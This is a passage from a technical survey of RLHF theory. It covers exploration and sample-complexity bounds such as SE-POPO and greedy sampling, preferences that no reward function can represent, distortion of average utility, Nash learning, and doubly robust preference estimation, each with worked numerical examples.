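However, the least covered pair may be two bad responses, and learning which is better doesn't help find a good policy. The formula also doesn't account for how predictable the label is, so it scores a pair with a nearly certain outcome as highly as an evenly matched one.

### Why the second response matters

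Suppose a prompt has responses with rewards of 10, 8 and 0. The best response beats the worst 99.995% of the time, and the second-best beats it 99.966% of the time. Distinguishing the top two by their win rates against the worst would take tens of thousands of labels. If labelers instead compared each of the top two with a response of reward 8, the win rates would be 88% and 50%, and a few dozen labels would usually be enough.

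Li and Yan (2025) use these rewards, among others, to show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that optimism does not solve the problem. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the top two responses with probability 1/10,000, and the algorithm compares each new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO does. With probability at least 1/64, every comparison for 10,000 rounds is either a win over the worst response or a tie. The algorithm then gives the top two responses equally often and loses about 0.93 in the regularized objective at $\beta=0.1$.

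Drawing both responses from the optimistic policy can also fail. In another of Li and Yan's examples, $a_0$ has a reward of 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 0, and the bonus measures uncertainty relative to a fixed policy that mostly gives $a_0$. If the first round doesn't include $a_0$, the other two look uncertain, so the policy keeps producing them. Labelers then compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, which gives no information about how the reward of either differs from that of $a_0$. When the largest allowed reward is $10\beta$, the policy gives $a_0$ less than once in 22,000 responses, and with probability at least 16% it loses at least half a point of reward per round for 11,000 rounds.

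### A bound that is polynomial in the reward range

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) change both the bonus and the source of the second response. They assume that rewards lie in an interval of length $R_{\max}\ge1$ and measure suboptimality in true reward, without a KL penalty.

Previous proofs converted errors in preference probabilities into errors in reward, at the cost of the familiar factor of about $e^{R_{\max}}$. Chen and colleagues first bound a different quantity, the preference regret against a comparison policy $\pi_{\text{cmp}}$:

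$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y_t\succ y')\big],\qquad y_t\sim\pi_t,\quad y'\sim\pi_{\text{cmp}},$$

where $y^*$ is the best response to the prompt. Their inner algorithm, POPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_{\text{cmp}}$. It then chooses the reward $r$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big],$$

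with $y$ from the best KL-regularized policy for $r$ and $y'$ from $\pi_{\text{cmp}}$. The second term is the bonus. It favors rewards under which the new policy would often beat the comparison policy. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, raising an already enormous reward further adds almost nothing to the bonus.

When preference probabilities are linear in $d$ features, the preference regret grows like $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the KL penalty. No factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$ appears. To convert this into regret in true reward, Chen and colleagues prove that if $y$ is at most 1 point better than $y'$, then

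$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\ \le\ 20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Under this condition, $y$ beats $y'$ at most 73% of the time, so a better response can still win noticeably more often. The factor $R_{\max}$ is needed because the win rate can rise by only a limited amount, while the reward can rise by up to $R_{\max}$.

The comparison policy therefore has to be fairly good, which the reference policy may not be. The full algorithm, SE-POPO, starts with the reference policy as the comparison policy and improves on it in stages. Each stage runs POPO against the current comparison policy and uses the result as the next one. Even a weak comparison policy is useful at first because the best response beats it almost every time, so POPO learns a policy that also beats it much more than half the time. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a gain of 1 point. After about $R_{\max}$ stages, the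 comparison policy is good enough for the conversion to work.

The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a finite class $\mathcal R$, that preference probabilities are linear as above, and that the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy is bounded. With $\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ stages of $T$ rounds each and $\beta$ shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt T$, SE-POPO finds a policy with suboptimality at most $\epsilon$, with high probability, using

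$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. According to Chen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues had suspected that exponential dependence on the reward range might be unavoidable. The theorem doesn't make large reward differences cheaper to estimate. SE-POPO avoids having to estimate them, by comparing good responses with other good ones.

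A factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$ in regret becomes a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the number of comparisons. Ignoring other constants, at $R_{\max}=5$, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 3.5 times as large as $e^{2R_{\max}}$, but at $R_{\max}=10$ it is about 50 times smaller. The improvement therefore matters for prompts with very lopsided preferences, such as questions with one correct answer. The theorem treats $d$ as fixed. If rewards are linear and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, preference probabilities are not linear in the same features, so $d$ is not simply the number of reward features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models with a more general complexity measure.

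The KL condition is much weaker than coverage. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, its coverage coefficient is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses preference regret to avoid the exponential factor. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Their bound is polynomial in the reward range and the number of possible responses. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in the KL-regularized objective is proportional to $\epsilon^{-(2+\beta)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they conjecture that removing the exponential factor requires a slower rate. Their theorem covers a single prompt, and language models have far too many possible responses for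 the bound to be informative.

### Benchmark results

The full bonus requires sampling new responses throughout training, which was too slow for Chen and colleagues. Their experiments use a simpler bonus that only lowers the probability of the comparison policy's responses. They prove that this simplification changes the bound only slightly when $\beta$ is small.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model provided the labels. The table shows the results after the third iteration. The same reward model judged the results in the first two columns.

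| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO came first in every test scored by a judge, but it led XPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 points when the judge was the one used in training. Its larger gains came on public benchmarks with a different judge, which Chen and colleagues consider a poor guide to practical performance. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. These comparisons did not vary the reward range, so they don't test the theorem's main claim.

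A separate experiment with iterative DPO tested the choice of second response more directly. After two iterations, the win rate against the initial model was almost the same whether the second response came from the current policy (86.95%) or the initial model (86.83%). But the average reward was higher with the current policy, at −3.35 compared with −4.09. When the second response came from the initial model, the distribution of rewards barely changed in the third iteration. We would expect this if the policy already won so often that further wins carried little information.

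### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues also prove an online version of the fixed-dataset result described earlier. In each round, their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best KL-regularized policy for it. It then draws one response from that policy and one from the reference policy, and gets a label for which is preferred. The algorithm is greedy because it uses the fitted reward without an exploration bonus, although the policy is still random. Its regret in the KL-regularized objective grows only like $\log T$.

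The KL penalty makes this possible by keeping every candidate policy random. With rewards between 0 and 1, each candidate's response probabilities stay within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, as described earlier. Any two candidates therefore have a density ratio of at most $e^{2/\beta}$, so responses from one always cover the other to some degree.

The penalty also makes small reward errors cheap. If $J_\beta$ is the regularized objective, $\pi^*$ its best policy and $\hat r_t$ the fitted reward in round $t$, then

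$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_t)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)\ \le\ \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some weighted average of the fitted and true rewards. In the first section's example with two presidential answers, overestimating the reward difference by 0.2 at $\beta=1$ costs 0.0044, while overestimating it by 0.1 costs 0.0011. Halving the error divides the loss by four.

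Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof for directly observed rewards:

1. After $t$ rounds, the squared reward error, averaged over the policies that generated the data, is at most of order $\log(NT/\delta)/t$ for a class of $N$ reward functions.
2. Moving from those policies to $\pi'$ multiplies the error by at most $e^{2/\beta}$.
3. The loss in round $t$ is therefore proportional to $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$.

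They prove a bound of the same order for comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \lesssim\ \frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

Wu and colleagues' bound also contains the eluder dimension, which this proof removes. As with fixed datasets, the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ grows as $\beta$ shrinks, from about 7 at $\beta=1$ to about 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of $\beta$ in InstructGPT, and the bound would be meaningless at those values. A reward range wider than 1 makes the exponent even larger.

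The logarithmic rate is therefore consistent with Xie and colleagues' example in which passive sampling fails. In that example, a greedy algorithm may also run for more than 100,000 rounds before the better response appears, and the constant in the bound is large enough to allow this. A strong KL penalty removes most of the need to explore, but a weak one does not.

Wang and colleagues' regret bound for sampling with an optimistic bonus is of order $\min\{d_{\text E}/\beta,\sqrt{d_{\text E}T}\}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d_{\text E}$ is the eluder dimension. It has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. If $d_{\text E}=4{,}096$ and $T=10{,}000$, the greedy bound is smaller only when $\beta$ is above about 0.36, ignoring constants. Comparing upper bounds can be misleading, but in their simulation with three prompts, three responses and directly observed rewards, greedy sampling also had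 lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and the bonus did better when the penalty was very weak. In Wu and colleagues' simulations at $\beta=1$, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than sampling with a bonus.

### Regularized and unregularized targets

Greedy sampling needs about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons for an error of $\epsilon$, and SE-POPO needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. These rates don't show that greedy sampling is better, because its error is measured relative to the best KL-regularized policy, while SE-POPO's is measured relative to the highest true reward.

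In the example with two presidential answers, the best regularized policy at $\beta=1$ has zero regularized regret, but its true reward is 0.70 below the optimum per round. Over 10,000 rounds this gap adds up to 7,000, and more labels would not reduce it.

A regularized guarantee implies an unregularized one, because the gap in true reward is at most the regularized gap plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best unregularized policy from the reference policy. But $\beta$ must shrink with the target error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy gives the best response 20% of the time, and we want an error of 0.1. Allowing half of that error for the KL term requires $\beta\approx0.03$, which makes the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ about $10^{28}$.

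In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) studies a third target, the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. He assumes that under every candidate reward, the best response to each prompt scores higher than all others by at least a fixed margin. The total regret of greedy online training then stays bounded however long training continues. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially in the number of comparisons. Once the reward errors are small compared with the margin, the top-ranked response is correct, even though the policy's probabilities are still changing.

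In Kang's simulation, which had six possible responses, total regret leveled off after about 100 rounds. Kang had searched for a problem with a clear margin. The simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet all its assumptions, because the class of rewards he fitted included one that scores all responses equally. With a language model, developers can't search all possible responses for the one with the highest score. They can rank a sample of responses, as in best-of-$n$, but the regret bound applies only when the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all possible responses.

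## Preferences that no single reward function can represent

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that some reward function reproduces every preference probability. The table shows two sets of preferences among responses A, B and C for which no such function exists.

| | Cycle | Consistent ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who prefer A to B | 70% | 70% |
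| Labelers who prefer B to C | 70% | 70% |
| Labelers who prefer A to C | 30% | 70% |
| Log-odds of A over C that the first two rows imply | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Actual log-odds of A over C | −0.85 | 0.85 |

If most labelers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle, and every ranking contradicts at least one of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough to detect one.

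In the last column, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the win rates. Log-odds must add up under the model, so A would have to beat C 84% of the time, as in the first section's example.

The section comparing DPO with a separate reward model described policy classes too small to contain the true reward. A larger class would fix that problem, but it would not let a single reward function represent arbitrary pairwise preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) counts $m-1$ free parameters in the Bradley–Terry model for $m$ responses, compared with $m(m-1)/2$ for arbitrary pairwise preferences. For ten responses, the counts are 9 and 45.

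### Pooling people who disagree

Pooling two groups of labelers with opposite tastes can produce preferences that violate the model, even if every labeler follows it. Suppose 70% of labelers have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 30% have 0, 5 and 10. Each labeler is then almost certain about every pair, so in the pooled data A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C about 70% of the time each, as in the last column of the table.

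Pooling the preferences of three groups can produce a cycle, even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. If equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with rewards of 8, 4 and 0 for first, second and third place, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 65% of the time. Pooling people who follow the model can't raise all three probabilities to 70%. Each person's probabilities match those of a random ranking drawn from the Plackett-Luce model, and any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences. The three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2 for each person and for any mixture of people. If all three were 70%, they would sum to 2.1, so at least some of the labelers would have to violate the model individually.

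### The triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any reward function. Let $f^*(x,y,y')$ be the log-odds that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$. Going around a triangle of responses $y$, $y'$ and $u$ gives the curl,

$$\mathrm{curl}=f^*(x,y,y')+f^*(x,y',u)+f^*(x,u,y),$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average of its square when all three responses come independently from the distribution that supplies the compared responses.

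The triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the log-odds are reward differences, each reward enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the curl is zero. Conversely, suppose every triangle sums to zero. Since swapping two responses flips the sign of their log-odds, any third response $u$ gives

$$f^*(x,y,y')=f^*(x,y,u)-f^*(x,y',u).$$

Averaging over $u$ turns the right side into a difference $s^*(x,y)-s^*(x,y')$, where $s^*(x,y)$ is the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response. So $s^*$ is a reward function that reproduces every preference.

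When the triangle-curl is positive, it limits how well any reward can fit. Let $\mathcal L^*$ be the lowest logistic loss that any predictor could reach, including one that treats every pair separately. Write $\Delta_s=s(x,y)-s(x,y')$ for the reward difference under a candidate $s$ from a class $\mathcal S$. Wills and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*\ \le\ \frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{\mathcal I}{24}.$$

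The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the excess loss is at most 1/8 of the mean squared error in the log-odds. That error splits into two parts because $\Delta_{s^*}$ is the reward difference closest to $f^*$ in mean square. One part is the mean squared distance from $\Delta_s$ to $\Delta_{s^*}$, which a larger class can reduce to zero. The other is the mean square of the residual $f^*-\Delta_{s^*}$. The residual averages to zero over either response, so when we average its squared curl, the cross terms vanish and three equal terms remain. The mean squared residual is therefore $\mathcal I/3$.

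The lower bound needs more conditions. If the true preference probabilities and those predicted by every reward in the class all lie strictly between $a$ and $1-a$, then the loss has a second derivative of at least $a^2$ over the relevant range, and

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*\ \ge\ \frac{a^2}{6}\,\mathcal I.$$

### The cost of a 70% cycle

Suppose the three responses in the cycle are equally likely. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the curl is 2.54 in one direction around the triangle and −2.54 in the other. Three random draws give three different responses with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero otherwise. The triangle-curl is therefore $\frac29\times2.54^2\approx1.44$, and the upper bound is 0.060 nats.

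The actual minimum is 0.055. By symmetry, the best rewards are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. This adds 0.082 nats to the loss on each pair of different responses, which make up two thirds of all pairs. More comparisons or a larger network cannot reduce this loss, because no reward function does better than equal rewards.

The lower bound is much looser. If every reward in the class predicts probabilities between 30% and 70%, the bound is about 0.02 nats. If the class allows predictions as extreme as 1% and 99%, the bound is only 0.00002 nats, although the minimum is still 0.055.

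For the consistent ordering, the triangle-curl is 0.16, the upper bound is 0.0066 and the actual minimum is 0.0056. The best fit has rewards of 0.58, 0 and −0.58, so it predicts 64%, 64% and 76% instead of 70% for each pair, but it ranks all three responses correctly. A positive triangle-curl therefore doesn't imply a wrong ranking. Wills and colleagues show that the accuracy lost in predicting which response labelers prefer is at most $\sqrt{2(\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*)}$. That limit is about 11 percentage points here, but the best fit loses no accuracy.

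### What a finite dataset adds

Wills and colleagues also bound the loss after training on $n$ comparisons. They assume that $s^*$ is bounded by $B$ and Hölder-smooth with exponent $h\le1$, that a ReLU network represents the score (a policy's implicit reward in the case of DPO), and that the network's outputs are clipped to between $-B$ and $B$. If training finds the network with the lowest loss on the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

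$$\mathcal L(\hat s)-\mathcal L^*\ \le\ C\,(L_0N_0)^{-4h/d}+\frac{\mathcal I}{24}+8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L_0$ and $N_0$ set the network's depth and width, $d$ is the dimension of the input, $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the clipped class, and $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$. A larger network reduces the first term but can increase the third. More data reduces the last two terms. Changing the network or the sample size does not affect the second term.

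In the cycle, with $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is 0.058 at 10,000 comparisons, about as large as the curl term. At a million comparisons it is 0.0058, so misspecification matters more. Halving the first term with $d=4{,}096$ and $h=1$ would require multiplying $L_0N_0$ by $2^{1024}$. The theorem shows that a large enough network removes approximation error, but not why a network of practical size would.

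Developers could estimate the curl by collecting many labels on all three pairs of a triple. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error at these preference rates is about 0.38. That is small enough to detect the cycle's curl of 2.54, but barely small enough to detect the consistent ordering's curl of 0.85. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work. Their theory also excludes preferences on which all labelers agree, because the log-odds would be infinite.

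### What fitting recovers

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no reward function fits the preferences, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. DPO minimizes the same divergence when its policy class is too small. In both cases, the result therefore depends on the choice of pairs, even with unlimited labels.

In the 70% cycle, if all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and the tuned policy stays at the reference policy. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each other pair, the fitted rewards are 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. At $\beta=0.1$ and with a uniform reference policy, the tuned policy then gives A 97% of the time, although labelers would prefer C to the policy's answers 69% of the time. Shifting the extra comparisons to another pair would change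 which response the tuned policy gives most often.

To test this account, Pukdee and colleagues altered simulated preferences so that they no longer followed the Bradley-Terry model but still had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 brought the learned reward closer to that fit for both the original and altered preferences. The average error in preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered ones.

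They also give a condition under which preference data follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is that one process generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one. The reward is then the log-ratio of the two processes' probabilities for a response. Editing a rejected response to make the preferred one breaks this independence, so the model may not hold for such data. The reward that fits a dataset therefore depends on how developers built the dataset, as well as on people's preferences.

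### Representation error and aggregation error

A reward model scores features of a response, so it gives the same reward to any responses with the same features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the errors that this causes from the errors caused by disagreement. Let $p$ be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and let $p_\phi$ be its average over all pairs with the same features $\phi$. Then

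$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{representation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta_r))\big]}_{\text{aggregation error}},$$

where each KL divergence compares two probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. The equation is exact because $\sigma(\Delta_r)$ takes the same value for all pairs that $\phi$ cannot tell apart.

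Their example is a cycle in which each preference has probability 2/3. If the features don't distinguish A from C, then $p_\phi$ is 1/2 for every pair, and equal rewards match it perfectly. The representation error is 0.038 nats and the aggregation error is zero. If the features distinguish all three responses, the representation error is zero, but $p_\phi$ now contains the cycle, which no reward function can fit, so the aggregation error is 0.038 nats.

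Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff and argue that the best number of features depends on the dataset. The example doesn't support that conclusion, since the total is 0.038 both times. Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because any reward that uses the coarser features is still available. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, representation error fell and aggregation error rose with the number of features, as predicted. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. If each set of features refines the previous one, the rise beyond that number must come from how the rewards were fitted or restricted.

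### How much average utility is lost

Excess loss measures how badly the reward fits, but a developer may care more about how well the resulting policy serves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, where each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Person $i$ has a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b[u_i(y)-u_i(y')])$, where a larger $b$ means more consistent choices. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility of any allowed policy to the average utility of the policy the method returns, so the ideal distortion is 1.

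Their main results use the quantity

$$D_b=\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF and DPO | at most $D_b^2$, and at least about $b$ for large $b$ | at least exponential in $b$ |
| Nash learning (described below) | $D_b$ | $D_b$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $D_b$ | at least $D_b$ |

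The table describes the limit as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. If people choose their least preferred response over their most preferred one 1% of the time, $b$ is 4.6, $D_b$ is 2.34 and $D_b^2$ is 5.5. RLHF and DPO share a row because Gölz and colleagues assume an unrestricted policy class.

No method can achieve a distortion of 1, as the following example shows. Take $b=4.6$, and suppose that 2.3% of people have utility 1 for response A and 0 for all others, while everyone else has utility 0 for A and 0.01 for the others. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly, so with one label per person the data contain no information about which response is A. But A's average utility is 0.023 and that of every other response is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. With many responses, a method is unlikely to find A because it can only guess.

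The absolute loss in this example is 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the absolute loss is small.

RLHF can do far worse when a KL limit applies and the compared responses don't resemble the reference policy's. Let $b=10$, and suppose one person in 5,000 has utilities of 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, while everyone else has 0.1, 0 and 1. Almost everyone prefers C, but because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, about 25 times in 100,000 compared with 22. If C appears in the data 30,000 times as often as each of A and B, the comparisons with C determine the fitted rewards, and B scores above A.

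Now suppose the reference policy outputs A and B half the time each and almost never outputs C. A KL limit of $\log2$ nats lets the policy move entirely to A or B but not to C. RLHF moves it to B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, although A has an average utility of 0.1. RLHF therefore loses a factor of 500, while Nash learning could lose at most a factor of 5.

The exponential lower bound comes from a construction of this kind. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even at a fixed $b$, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as most theorems in the earlier sections assume. The result is therefore more reason to worry about comparisons of responses from other models than about comparisons of responses sampled from the model being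 trained.

### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback does without a reward. It estimates the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a labeler prefers one response to another and looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

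Both policies are penalized for moving away from the reference policy. The game is symmetric, so without these penalties its solution wins at least half the time against every policy. In the 70% cycle, that solution gives each response a third of the time and wins exactly half the time against any policy, while always giving A would lose to C 70% of the time. In the consistent ordering, the solution is to always give A.

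The proof of the distortion bound relies on this property. If $U(\pi)$ is the average utility of policy $\pi$, Gölz and colleagues bound the probability that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ by a linear expression:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\frac12\ \le\ b\Big[\frac14U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\Big],\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(b)-\frac12}{b}.$$

The coefficient 1/4 is the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $b$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero. The ratio of the two average utilities is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)=D_b$. The argument works for any convex set of allowed policies, including one defined by a limit on the chi-squared divergence.

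### Why covering one good policy is not enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, pessimistic methods only need data that cover one good policy. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one policy is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems in which the data cover a Nash policy well, with a largest density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm returns a policy with an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of these problems, no matter how many comparisons it is given. The duality gap measures how exploitable a policy is, and a gap of 1/8 means that some rival policy beats it about 53% of the time.

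A simpler example shows why. Suppose labelers compare only A and B, which tie, and nobody has compared C with anything. Two possibilities fit the data:

- A beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats B. Always giving A is then a Nash policy.
- B beats C 75% of the time, and C always beats A. Always giving B is then a Nash policy.

If the data come from a reference policy that gives A half the time and B the other half, the Nash policy has a coverage coefficient of only 2 in either case. But no number of comparisons between A and B can distinguish the two cases. An equal mixture of A and B loses to C 62.5% of the time in both. The safest policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and even then some response beats it 58% of the time.

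When a reward function exists, two responses A and B that tie have equal rewards, so a third response C must have the same chance of beating each of them. This need not hold for general preferences, so the data must also show how the Nash policy fares against its possible opponents.

Unilateral coverage provides this information by requiring data that cover every pairing of a Nash policy with another policy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites proofs that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning in zero-sum games. The condition is demanding for language models because the other policy can be any policy, including one that always gives a very rare response. Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO that needs a weaker, local form of coverage, but still more than coverage of a single policy.

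In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) show that pessimism is unnecessary when unilateral coverage holds and the objective includes the KL penalty. They estimate the payoffs by least squares and solve the resulting game. The duality gap of the regularized game falls as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for earlier pessimistic methods. The reason is similar to the one for greedy sampling. A small change in the opponent's policy changes the best KL-regularized reply only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that change. Solving the game exactly is impractical for a language model, so they also analyze repeated self-play, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ iterations.

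### An estimate that survives one wrong model

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler target than the Nash policy. It maximizes $p^*(\pi)$, the probability that a labeler prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from the reference policy. This target also requires no reward function, but it compares $\pi$ with only one opponent. In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference policy, every policy scores 50%, so the target does not favor the unbeatable mixture over always giving A.

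We can estimate $p^*(\pi)$ in two obvious ways. As before, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the responses in comparison $i$, both drawn from the reference policy, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the labeler prefers $a_i$. We omit the prompt from the notation.

The direct method fits a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$, draws new responses from $\pi$ and averages their predicted win rates against $a_i$ and $b_i$, so its estimate is wrong if $\hat g$ is wrong.

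Importance weighting needs no preference model. It multiplies each observed win by $\hat w(y)=\pi(y)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, an estimate of how many times as likely $\pi$ is as the reference policy to produce the winning response, and averages $\frac12[\hat w(a_i)t_i+\hat w(b_i)(1-t_i)]$. The result is wrong if $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is wrong, which can happen when the responses came from a different model or several models.

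The doubly robust estimate starts with the direct method and uses the weights to correct its prediction errors on the observed labels:

$$\hat p(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,a_i)+\hat g(y,b_i)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\hat w(a_i)-\hat w(b_i)\big]\big[t_i-\hat g(a_i,b_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

To find its bias, let $e=\hat g-g^*$ be the error of the preference model and $w$ the true weight. Averaged over the data, the direct part is too high by $\mathbb E[w(y)\,e(y,y')]$, where $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the true reference policy. The average of $t_i-\hat g$ for a given pair is $-e$, and swapping the two responses flips the sign of $e$, so the correction subtracts $\mathbb E[\hat w(y)\,e(y,y')]$. What remains is

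$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E\big[(w(y)-\hat w(y))\,e(y,y')\big].$$

The bias is an average of products of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is usually small.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, A beats B 80% of the time, and $\pi$ always gives A. Then the true $p^*(\pi)$ is 0.65. If the preference model predicts that A beats B only 60% of the time, the direct method gives 0.55. If the estimated reference policy gives A 40% of the time, importance weighting gives 0.81. Combining these two faulty models gives 0.675.

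To train a policy, Xu and colleagues maximize this estimate minus a KL penalty. The policy's shortfall from the best one in its class has order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|\;\|\hat g-g^*\|,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class and the norms are root-mean-square errors. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a similar bound applies to the true reward. Their corresponding bound for PPO contains the whole error of the reward model, and their bound for DPO contains the whole error of the reference policy. The new method's bound contains only the product of the two.

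This still requires a form of all-policy coverage, because the theorem assumes bounded density ratios for every policy in the class. The ratios can be enormous for long responses, so in practice Xu and colleagues clip them, which can bring back some of the bias.

Their most direct test used movie reviews labeled by a sentiment classifier, so the true preferences and reference policy were known. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. When both were wrong, the estimate barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. Its error was much smaller when at least one was right, as the theory predicts.

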